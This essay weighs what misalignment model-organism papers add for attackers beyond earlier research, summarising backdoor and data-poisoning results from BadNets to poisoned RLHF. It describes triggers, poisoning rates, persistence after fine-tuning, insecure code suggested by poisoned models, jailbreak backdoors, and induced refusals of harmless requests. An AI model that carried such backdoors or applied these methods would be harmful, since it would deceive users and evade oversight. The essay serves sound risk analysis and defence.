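# What misalignment model organisms tell attackers beyond earlier backdoor and poisoning research

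## What would count as new information for an attacker?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Security researchers have published on backdoors since 2017, when the BadNets paper demonstrated them in image classifiers. They have also published on data poisoning, which means planting chosen examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The classical literature, meaning the research on both subjects from 2017 to the end of 2023, covers what a hostile outsider could do to a model and how a defender might notice.

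AI safety researchers began using the same techniques for a different purpose. They worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, perhaps while behaving well in every test. In 2023 they had almost no evidence about the most worrying kinds. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a post from researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed deliberately training models to show forms of misalignment so that others could study them. Such models are called model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. The best-known results are the Sleeper Agents paper of January 2024, on backdoors that survived safety training, and the emergent misalignment papers that began in 2025, on models that turned broadly harmful after narrow training.

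*Model Organisms of Misalignment* recommends starting with "maximal spoonfeeding", where the researcher explicitly prompts or trains the model to do the bad thing, and then giving less and less help to see whether the behaviour still emerges. The spoonfed end overlaps with attack research, because the researcher does more or less what an attacker would do. The post also raises five objections to its own programme, but none of them concerns what an attacker might learn from reading the papers. The objection about danger is that the models themselves might do harm, and the reply is that they are too weak for that and that the risk stays limited while nobody releases them.

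### How developers train a language model, and where an attacker can interfere

A language model is a neural network, and training sets its weights, or parameters, the huge collection of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual stages. Developers first gather and filter an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but will continue almost any text, helpful or not.

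Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers may give the model good answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and they reward the ones they prefer. Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training, so many people besides the original developer do it. For example, a firm can download a model whose parameters are public (an open-weight model) and fine-tune it on its own documents.

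Safety training aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Developers train the model on example answers, reward good answers, or penalise bad answers that testers have provoked. These methods all act on what the model does during training, so they don't directly correct a behaviour that never appears there, although it may still fade as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

Suppose an office uses a model to summarise its email. The summaries are accurate, except that they leave out every deadline when a message contains the words "blue heron". The omission is the backdoor and the phrase is the trigger. Checking a thousand ordinary summaries would reveal nothing wrong, but someone who knows the phrase can test how often the backdoor works by adding the phrase to 200 messages that contain deadlines. If 190 of the summaries omit them, the attack success rate, which is the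 share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears, is 95%.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes several points in the training pipeline where an attacker could interfere. Pre-training text comes from a wide range of public sources, some of which outsiders can alter. Fine-tuning examples and human ratings may come from large numbers of people, any of whom could be hostile. Both stages are open to data poisoning. An attacker can also tamper with a model's parameters before someone else downloads it and trains it further, which is weight poisoning (NIST's term is "model poisoning").

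In that last case, the office will probably fine-tune the model before using it, which could remove the backdoor. A backdoor persists if it survives later training by someone who does not know the trigger. The office might fine-tune on its own correspondence, which never mentions herons. If 180 of the 200 test summaries still lack their deadlines afterwards, the backdoor has persisted. If only four do, the training has almost entirely removed it. Surviving a firm's routine fine-tuning is different from surviving a developer's safety training. Vassilev and colleagues say in a single sentence that researchers have already demonstrated both. The largest question about the newer papers is whether attackers learned much from the second demonstration that they had not learned from the first.

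Two other kinds of bad training need no trigger. One is harmful fine-tuning, such as training the summariser until it writes the scam emails it used to refuse to write. The other leads to emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad answer. For example, someone might train the summariser only to drop deadlines from every message and find that it has also started giving dangerous medical advice.

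### Marginal uplift

A paper can be alarming and still be of no use to an attacker who has read the earlier ones. What matters for misuse is the difference the paper makes, its marginal uplift:

marginal uplift = P(success | old and new papers) − P(success | old papers alone)

P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given". The attacker, the target, the budget and the definition of success must be the same in both terms. For the office, success might mean that the heron backdoor still works after the firm has fine-tuned and deployed the model. The table shows this calculation with invented figures.

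| Attacker (all figures invented) | Old papers alone | Old and new papers | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who has never trained a model | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Competent engineer new to backdoors | 20% | 32% | +12 points |
| Specialist team | 85% | 86% | +1 point |
| The same engineer, reading a misleading paper | 20% | 13% | −7 points |

The engineer in between gains most from the new paper, because the novice cannot apply it and the specialists hardly need it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where people can use a piece of knowledge but could not discover it themselves. A single figure for a paper's uplift therefore means almost nothing unless it is tied to a particular kind of attacker.

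The bottom row is possible because an overstated finding about persistence can mislead attackers as well as frighten defenders. Suppose a paper reports that backdoors survive almost any later training, which is true of the models tested but false of the one the office uses. The engineer trusts the result, and the office's own fine-tuning removes the backdoor. The engineer would have had a better chance with only the older, more cautious papers to go on.

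Measured uplift can also come out below zero by chance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of the time. Four of 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, a difference of one person. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by more than two and a half, or anything in between. When Hong and colleagues pooled results across the tasks afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, though no effect was still within the range.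 If a trial of that size cannot settle whether AI helps or hurts, uplift from research papers is unlikely to be measured precisely, especially as the "old papers alone" group would have to consist of capable attackers who had missed the well-known new ones. Claims about a paper's uplift have to be argued from a close comparison of what the old and new papers contain.

The formula also omits how many people attempt an attack, since it gives only the chance that an attempt succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "efficacy uplift", a higher probability that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", more attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. Marginal uplift as defined above is efficacy uplift. A much-discussed paper that gave attackers no new information could still increase the number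 of attacks.

### The baseline

Much of this way of thinking comes from the dispute over open-weight models. Some people pointed to harmful things such models could do, and others replied that criminals could already do them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for estimating marginal risk, the additional risk to society compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if people can find the same information through a web search.

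Kapoor and colleagues proposed that an analyst name the threat and the likely attackers, describe the risk and defences that existed before, present evidence of what the new thing adds to that risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. They assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against this standard and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may be perfectly sound, but it cannot show by itself that the risk increased.

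They reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers have had automated tools for years and defenders can run the same tools first. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because fine-tuned open models let non-experts produce images of a specific person far more easily than older software did. The weights were public in both cases, but the baseline and the state of the defences differed. The same method can be applied to publications with little change, by substituting a new paper for the open model and the classical literature for web search.

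Analysts have been slow to make this comparison, even for models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the counterfactual risk of open-weight models as unclear, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) correctly starts by estimating the risk without AI, using historical rates, case studies and expert review, before estimating what AI adds.

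A strong baseline can make uplift impossible to measure. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) defines misuse uplift as an attacker's success rate on harmful tasks with a capable, guarded model, minus the rate on the same tasks with a weak model that refuses nothing. It found that internet searches and unguarded open-weight models were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. If the weak model already solves 95% of a test, the strong one can show an uplift of at most five points, however dangerous it is. Similarly, if older methods already produced backdoors that fired on nearly every triggered input, a near-perfect attack success rate in a new backdoor paper is not evidence of uplift. The evidence has to come from something that the older methods failed at or that nobody had tried.

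### Attack and defence

Marginal uplift measures only how much a publication helps attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much a piece of published knowledge helps people cause harm compared with how much it helps others prevent it. To assess the help to attackers, they ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it. For defenders, they ask whether a good fix exists and how hard it would be to spread.

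By this reckoning, publishing a software flaw usually favours defence, because the vendor can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems, building by building. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Publishing research on backdoors could favour either side. If routine safety training removes them, developers already have an easy fix and are applying it. If it does not, publication helps defenders only to the extent that it leads them to a better defence, while attackers can use the research at once.

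Shevlane and Dafoe also object to a common defence of publishing risky papers, which is that each adds only a little to what is already in print. They would exclude that consideration from the decision to publish and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten papers each add two points of uplift, together they add twenty, even though each researcher could truthfully say that their own paper added little. This is a good reason not to treat small uplift as sufficient grounds for publishing. It is a weaker reason to avoid measuring the increments, because the total can't be calculated without them.

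### Five kinds of information

An attacker can learn several things from one paper, and some lose their value faster than others. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes the dangers of a general idea, of specific data such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, and of drawing attention to something already known. For papers about backdoors and misalignment, a finer division into five kinds of information is more useful.

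The most basic information an attacker can gain is that an attack is possible. Bostrom points out that demonstrating that something can be done, such as building a nuclear bomb, may make it more likely that someone else will succeed in doing it. Even without instructions, someone who learns that a backdoor can survive safety training knows that the effort of building one might not be wasted. Later demonstrations, on larger models or under more frightening names, add to this information only to the extent that earlier ones left doubt.

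Instructions for carrying out an attack are a separate kind of information. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a range, from publications that contain everything an attacker needs to ones that are useless without heavy investment and further knowledge. A model-organism paper can use an old method for a new purpose, so each of its techniques needs to be checked against the earlier backdoor and poisoning literature.

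An attacker can also learn how reliable an attack is, including how often it works, on which models, and what makes it fail. Researchers are unusually good at supplying this information because their experiments are designed to measure it and defenders need the same numbers. A paper is also most likely to mislead on this point, as happened to the engineer in the table. Bostrom's definition covers only harm from true information, so the uplift formula has to account for false information separately.

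A paper may also show which target is worth choosing. An adversary has to search among many ways to do harm, and Bostrom argues that experts shorten the search when they single out the most potent ones, even if every idea they mention has been public for years. Pointing out that the ideas were already published is a weaker defence of a new paper if the literature is large and the new paper is the one everybody reads. Of the five, this is probably the hardest to quantify.

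The last category is ready-made materials: datasets, code and trained models. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a scientific insight most helps highly capable people who could not quite have reached it alone. They say code most helps less capable people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights most help anyone who cannot afford the training. A research group can therefore publish a finding with nothing new in it and still give someone a working model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.

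## What did backdoor research from 2017 to 2021 already show?

In 2017, training a good image classifier could take weeks of computation, so many people paid a cloud service to do it or adapted a model that somebody else had published. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier could build a network that passed a customer's accuracy checks but misread any image with a particular mark on it. Within four years, researchers had extended the attack to language models and code completion, and had measured how well backdoors survive further training by the customer.

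### How mislabelled images teach a second rule

Gu and colleagues began with a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a bright pixel or a small pattern to a corner of each copy, and gave the copies wrong labels. In one version the label of every marked digit moved up by one, so that a marked 3 counted as a 4. Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together. (Other attacks soon managed without wrong labels.)

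Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error over all the examples. A network that ignored the mark would get nearly all the marked copies wrong, whereas one that reads the digit and also checks for the mark can get both kinds right. If the network has spare capacity, learning to respond to the mark therefore reduces the error without making the network worse at reading unmarked digits. Gu and colleagues pictured two networks side by side, one reading digits and one looking for the mark, with a final stage that chooses between their answers. A supplier can't deliver that design because the customer specifies the network's structure, but ordinary training fitted both jobs into the single network. When the researchers inspected it, some filters in its first layer appeared to be dedicated to detecting the mark.

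A network trained without a backdoor misread 0.50% of the test digits. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of the unmarked digits and gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99% of those with the attacker's mark. A customer who tested both on ordinary images would have had no reason to prefer the network without the backdoor. The attack worked when marked images made up 10% of the training data. An outsider would find it hard to slip in that many, but a supplier who runs the whole training process could easily add them.

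Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, have since worked out why ordinary accuracy suffers so little, for a much simpler model: a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. Let π be the fraction of one class's examples that the attacker marks and mislabels. For small π, they proved that

accuracy on clean inputs = accuracy without poisoning + O(π²)

The last term shrinks at least as fast as the square of the poisoned fraction π, so cutting π from 10% to 1% reduces the effect on accuracy by a factor of about a hundred. The poisoned examples shift the neuron's output on clean inputs, but this makes one class easier to recognise by about as much as it makes the other harder, so the two effects nearly cancel in the average.

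Average accuracy can also hide a drop in one class, as the traffic-sign experiments in *BadNets* showed. They used about 8,600 images of American roads with stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But in the network backdoored with the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed that drop.

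Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Another version of the backdoor made the network give a random wrong label to any stickered sign. That network labelled only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for a network without the backdoor.

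### Swedish traffic signs

*BadNets* already tested whether a backdoor persists when a network is adapted to a new task. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who downloads the backdoored network for American traffic signs and adapts it to Swedish signs, which the dataset divides into five classes instead of three. The customer has only clean Swedish images and knows nothing about the sticker. For comparison, the researchers adapted an American network without the backdoor in the same way.

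| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The sticker covers part of the sign, so it lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points even in the network without the backdoor. It lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points, so the backdoor itself accounts for roughly 11. The neurons that had responded to the sticker in the American network also responded to it in the Swedish one. The abstract of *BadNets* gives a larger drop of 25%, which appears to come from a strengthened version. That version scored 45.1% on signs with the sticker and was also worse on clean signs, at 68.3%.

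The backdoor persisted in the Swedish network, but in a much weaker form. The original American network, in which Gu and colleagues traced the sticker-detecting neurons, misclassified almost every sign with the trigger. The Swedish network derived from it still classified most triggered signs correctly.

The retraining was also easy for the backdoor to survive, because the customer retrained only the last three layers, from scratch, and left the earlier ones, which extract visual features, unchanged. This was a popular way to adapt image networks at the time. The neurons that detected the sticker were in the earlier layers, so the retraining could only change how the later layers used their signal.

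*Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) extended this with "latent" backdoors. An attacker plants one in a widely used "teacher" model, targeting a label that the model does not yet have. The backdoor does nothing until a customer adapts the teacher to a task that includes that label. The customer's own training then completes the backdoor.

### How much of a backdoor does fine-tuning remove?

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), from the *BadNets* group, rebuilt three published backdoors in *Fine-Pruning*. The first made a face-recognition network identify anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second used a pattern of noise as the trigger in a network that recognises spoken digits. The third was the traffic-sign backdoor with random wrong labels. They then fine-tuned each network on clean data, as a cautious customer might, and measured how often the backdoor still worked.

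| Backdoor | Attack success rate, no defence | After fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The effect of fine-tuning alone therefore ranged from removing the backdoor completely to hardly affecting it. The traffic-sign attack is the easiest of the three for the attacker, since any wrong label counts as a success. This paper showed in 2018 that backdoors can survive clean fine-tuning, but not reliably.

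The last column shows the defence that Liu and colleagues recommended. The customer runs clean data through the network, deletes the neurons that are hardly ever active, and then fine-tunes what remains. This lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The fine-tuning took a few minutes on good hardware, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days.

### Why fine-tuning can miss a backdoor

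Fine-tuning changes each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much the model's error on the training examples would change if that parameter changed slightly. For a parameter w, one step of training is

new w = old w − η × (gradient of the error with respect to w)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If changing a parameter would make no difference to the error, its gradient is zero and it stays as it was.

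That can happen to the parts of a network that recognise a trigger. In the networks that Liu and colleagues studied, a neuron outputs zero unless its total input is positive, so a neuron that responds only to the trigger outputs zero on every clean example. Slightly changing its weights doesn't affect the network's answers on the customer's training examples, so the training doesn't change those weights. In the office from the previous section, the correspondence used for fine-tuning never mentions herons, so the parameters that respond to "blue heron" would have little influence on the summaries during fine-tuning, and their gradients would be close to zero.

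This also explains why deleting quiet neurons helps. The ones that clean data never activates are the ones that fine-tuning can't repair.

Dormant neurons don't explain all the results in *Fine-Pruning*. If they did, fine-tuning should have left all three backdoors intact, but it eliminated the one in the face-recognition network. The trigger neurons probably act through other weights that ordinary images do use, and changing those weights can disconnect the trigger from the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also built backdoors that shared neurons with ordinary behaviour, to evade pruning. Fine-tuning should be better at removing these, since clean data activates the same neurons. It was better for traffic signs, where the attack success rate fell from 89.9% to 41.9%, but for spoken digits the rate fell from 78% to 52%, a slightly smaller reduction than for the original backdoor. Dormancy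 is one reason backdoors persist, but an attacker could not use it to predict how well a given backdoor would last.

### Poisoned weights in language models

By 2020, people who worked with text, like those who worked with images, commonly downloaded a large pre-trained model, very often Google's BERT, and fine-tuned it to sort text into categories. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) tested whether an attacker could publish a version of BERT with a backdoor that would still work after a victim fine-tuned it. This was a harder test of persistence than the Swedish signs experiment, because the victim's fine-tuning updated all the weights.

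The victims in these experiments wanted to classify film reviews as positive or negative, detect toxic posts, or filter spam. The attacker wanted the model to classify any text containing a trigger word as positive, harmless or legitimate. Kurita and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which they called the "label flip rate". It is the share of negative, toxic or spam texts that the model put into the attacker's preferred category after the researchers added the trigger.

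They compared a simple method, which trains the model on marked and mislabelled examples much as *BadNets* did, with more elaborate ones that account for the victim's fine-tuning. In some runs the attacker had the victim's dataset, and in others only a different dataset for a similar task. The ranges in the table cover both cases.

| Victim's task | Unpoisoned model | Simple method | Most elaborate method |
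|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.2% | 14.5–100% | 100% |
| Toxic posts | 7.3% | 74.2–99.2% | 96.7–100% |
| Spam | 0.4% | 97.1–97.3% | 57.8–60.5% |

For film reviews, the simple method flipped 100% of labels in three of four settings. It failed in the fourth, where the attacker had prepared the backdoor on IMDb reviews and the victim fine-tuned on a different collection with much shorter texts. There it flipped only 14.5% of labels, not far above the 4.2% in a model with no backdoor. It also reduced ordinary accuracy from 92.9% to 83.1%, so the victim might well have discarded the model.

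The high figures for spam are misleading for a similar reason. The simple method ruined the filter, cutting its score on a standard measure of classification quality from 99 to 41 out of 100. The most elaborate method did little harm when the attacker had the victim's data, but in that case it flipped only 57.8% of labels. Kurita and colleagues suspected that spam is hard to disguise because its signs are so obvious, such as repeated mentions of drugs and getting rich quickly.

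They also described mathematically how fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor. Let the backdoor loss measure how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. After one small step of the victim's training,

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (backdoor gradient · fine-tuning gradient)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, negative when they point in opposite directions, and zero when they have no parameters in common. If the victim's task barely touches the parameters that the trigger uses, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If the changes that help the victim's task hurt the backdoor, the product is negative, the backdoor loss rises, and the backdoor fades. Machine-learning researchers call this fading "catastrophic forgetting", and it affects useful skills as well as planted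 ones. The formula covers only a single step, but small amounts of forgetting can add up over a long fine-tuning run.

How much of a backdoor a model forgets depends on how the victim trains it. When Kurita and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the most elaborate backdoor flipped between 50% and 63% of labels, and the simple one between 10% and 40%. An unpoisoned model trained with the same settings lost two points of accuracy. Kurita and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning with a learning rate near the highest the model can tolerate could be an effective defence.

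Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, raised the learning rate further. On the same film-review task, the simple method and one of Kurita and colleagues' elaborate methods flipped between 12% and 18% of labels, compared with 8.9% for a model without a backdoor. They found that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's later layers and leaves the earliest ones almost untouched, so even a victim who updates every weight may in practice be retraining mainly the later layers, much as the customer did with the Swedish signs. Li and colleagues also built a more persistent backdoor, but it still flipped only 42% to 57% of labels under this training.

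A later experiment supports the view that a backdoor's persistence depends on which parameters the victim changes. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) put a backdoor into LLaMA, a much larger language model, and then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews. Updating all the parameters reduced the attack success rate to 14.19%, while four methods that update only a small number of parameters left it close to 100%. Many victims will have used methods of the second kind, because training a large model in full takes so much memory.

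An attacker in 2021 therefore knew that a backdoor could survive a victim's fine-tuning, and had some idea of when it would not. Kurita and colleagues had also released their code, so some of the ready-made materials were public.

### Poisoned code completion

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) targeted the tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. These are a more valuable target than film review classifiers, whose mistakes do little damage. The tools learn from thousands of public code repositories, and the owner of any repository can edit its files.

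One of their attacks concerned encryption. A programmer who encrypts data with a standard library has to choose a mode of operation. One option, ECB, is insecure because it encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption, which reveals something about the contents. The attack trained the tool to recommend ECB when the programmer makes this choice. The attacker never touches the victim's code. The trigger arises naturally in the victim's work, whereas the earlier attacks needed somebody to put a sticker on a sign or a word in a message.

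Schuster and colleagues could also aim the attack at one project. They trained the tool to recommend ECB only in files with features typical of a chosen repository, and a secure mode everywhere else. In one set of experiments, they tampered directly with a tool based on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Before the attack, ECB was never the top suggestion. Afterwards, it was the top suggestion in 73.6% of cases in the targeted repositories and 0.3% elsewhere. The poisoned tool would have seemed safer than the original to other users, because its average confidence in ECB outside the targeted repositories fell from 7.7% to 0.3%.

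Poisoning only the training data was less precise. ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of cases in the targeted repositories, but also in 22.0% of cases elsewhere. Even so, someone with no access to the tool could make it give bad security advice to a particular group of programmers. The 2024 Sleeper Agents paper also used insecure code as its hidden behaviour, so this kind of harm was not new to attackers.

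Schuster and colleagues called existing defences largely ineffective. Two methods for spotting the poisoned files did work badly, because they also flagged a large share of innocent files. But fine-pruning, the defence from 2018, reduced the 73.6% to zero on the GPT-2 tool. They objected that it also reduced accuracy, by up to 2.3 percentage points for the GPT-2 tool and up to 6.9 for an older design called Pythia, where some of the attacks also partly survived. This is a serious objection for a company that sells code completion, but the GPT-2 result is still evidence against the backdoor's persistence. Part of the reason may be that ordinary code also contains choices of encryption mode, mostly secure ones, so retraining on clean code can directly counteract the backdoor. Retraining could not do this if the trigger never appeared in clean data.

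### Narrow models and ordinary retraining

Most of the models in these experiments sorted digits, road signs, faces or short texts into a fixed list of categories, so the worst a backdoor could do was make them pick the wrong category. The code-completion tools could do more, and so could some of the models in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). In one of its attacks, GPT-2 continued ordinary passages normally but produced abusive text when the passage contained the trigger words. Zhang and colleagues reported that their attacks worked under different ways of fine-tuning the model. Researchers had therefore shown by 2020 that a backdoor could cause open-ended misbehaviour, although GPT-2 was a text predictor that nobody had trained to be helpful or to refuse harmful requests.

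The victim's later training was also seldom aimed at the bad behaviour. The customer with the Swedish signs wanted to recognise Swedish signs, and the people who fine-tuned BERT wanted to classify reviews or filter spam. The customer in *Fine-Pruning* did suspect a backdoor, but could only retrain on ordinary clean data in the hope of disturbing it. Unlike these victims, a developer doing safety training can have testers look for bad answers and then train the model against the ones they find. An attacker in 2021 could reasonably have guessed from the work on dormant neurons that a backdoor would survive this too, as long as the testers never came across the trigger. None of these experiments had tested that guess, and persistence tests on chat models came later.

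## What had poisoning of chat models shown by the end of 2023?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, backdoor researchers turned to chat models, which answer open-ended questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. To train these behaviors, developers usually first fine-tune a model on good answers to a wide range of instructions (instruction tuning), then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two answers.

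Both stages can use data from outsiders, and in 2023 researchers showed that a hostile contributor could poison either one. Others showed that anyone able to fine-tune a finished chat model could undo its safety training. Late in the year, one group made this loss of safety appear only when a trigger was present, then tested whether the backdoor would survive an attempt to restore the model's refusals. Of the work published before 2024, this comes closest to the claim that backdoors survive safety training.

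### A hundred poisoned examples

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who slips examples into the collections of instructions that developers gather from the public. Their first attack was meant to make the model judge any text containing a trigger phrase, usually "James Bond", as positive. They trained models on ten datasets about sentiment and abusive language, five of them poisoned. Then they tested the models on 13 other classification tasks, using negative texts with the phrase inserted.

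With 100 mislabelled examples, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. When the attacker could use only correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would pass, the figure was 55.6%. The training set had only about 5,000 examples, so the attacker controlled roughly 2% of it.

Earlier attacks on text classifiers had also made a trigger word change the label. The new finding was that the effect spread to tasks the attacker had not poisoned. An instruction-tuned model uses the same parameters for many tasks, and what it learns about a phrase in one task carries over to others.

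The second attack tried to ruin the model's output on any task whenever the phrase appeared. Wan and colleagues tested it on 119 tasks absent from the training data, including writing titles and rewriting questions. In the most effective version, inserting the phrase lowered scores by an average of 39.3 points, compared with about 8 points for an unpoisoned model. The poisoned model often produced only a character or two.

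One simple defence against the first attack was to stop training early. Making two passes through the data instead of ten cut the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, because the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the ordinary ones. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 4.5%, a loss the defender would have to accept without knowing whether anyone had poisoned the data.

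### Steering open-ended answers

A chat model can do harm without making an obvious mistake. Yan, Yadav and colleagues used a topic as the trigger in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023). When a user asked about Joe Biden, the model answered as if the question had ended with an instruction to describe him negatively. They called this instruction a virtual prompt.

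They tested the attack on Alpaca, a chat model built by training Meta's Llama on 52,000 instructions and answers. Poisoning 52 of the examples, or 0.1%, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. Poisoning ten times as many raised it only to 44.5%. That seems to be near the maximum for the questions they used, since a stronger model that was openly given the instruction answered negatively 44% of the time. Some of the questions, such as whom Biden served as vice president, leave little room for opinion.

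The effect varied by topic. At the higher poisoning rate, the share of negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suspected that pre-training data contains so much about abortion that a few hundred examples can't easily shift the model's attitude. In another test, poisoning made the model insert a harmless line of code into 39.6% of its answers to Python programming problems and 3% of its answers about Java.

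The trigger arises in ordinary use, as in the code-completion attacks of 2020. This might make the backdoor easier to remove by retraining on clean data, if that data includes balanced answers on the topic. Yan and colleagues did not retrain their poisoned models to test this. They found that a defender could filter the data before training by asking ChatGPT to rate each example and discarding those it rated poorly. In four of seven cases, this reduced the effect of the poisoning to about the level of a clean model.

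Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, also changed open-ended answers, but without a trigger. One attack made models mention a brand wherever it would fit. When asked to name Sweden's most famous companies, a poisoned model put McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. Another attack made models decline harmless requests with plausible excuses. For example, a model asked about a broken air conditioner replied that a language model has no access to the appliance. Measures of fluency barely changed. These attacks are data poisoning but not backdoors, and ordinary use would eventually expose them.

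The results in these papers conflict on whether larger models are easier to poison. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) highlights Wan and colleagues' finding that larger models seemed more susceptible. That was true of their first attack, in which a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million. But in their second attack, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, lost less accuracy than the smallest. Shu and colleagues found larger models more likely to insert the brand name, but a middle-sized one learned the needless refusals fastest. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, a larger model resisted the code insertion better than a smaller one but was about as prone to negative answers. An attacker could not have used these results to predict how a much larger model would respond.

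### Poisoned human feedback

RLHF gives an attacker less control than instruction tuning does. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score, r. The scores are meant to predict which of two answers, a and b, a person would choose:

P(person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A is 50%. If A scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's actual choices. Next, the chat model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

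In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an attacker among the people who compare a model's answers. The attacker writes harmful requests that contain a trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack works, the trained model will comply with any request that includes the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack by altering part of Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, and trained models based on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

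The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons), it did so in 42.5% of pairs with the trigger and 74.5% without it. The final chat model was much harder to corrupt. The researchers had to poison about 5% of the data (roughly 2,100 comparisons) to create a backdoor that worked on all kinds of harmful request, and 3% to create one limited to a single harmful subject. Model size made no clear difference.

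Part of the gap arises because the attacker has less control during reinforcement learning. In the comparisons, the attacker decides which answer is labeled better. In reinforcement learning, the attacker's prompts are still used, but the chat model generates the answers and the reward model scores them, so a harmful answer can be rewarded only if the chat model happens to produce one.

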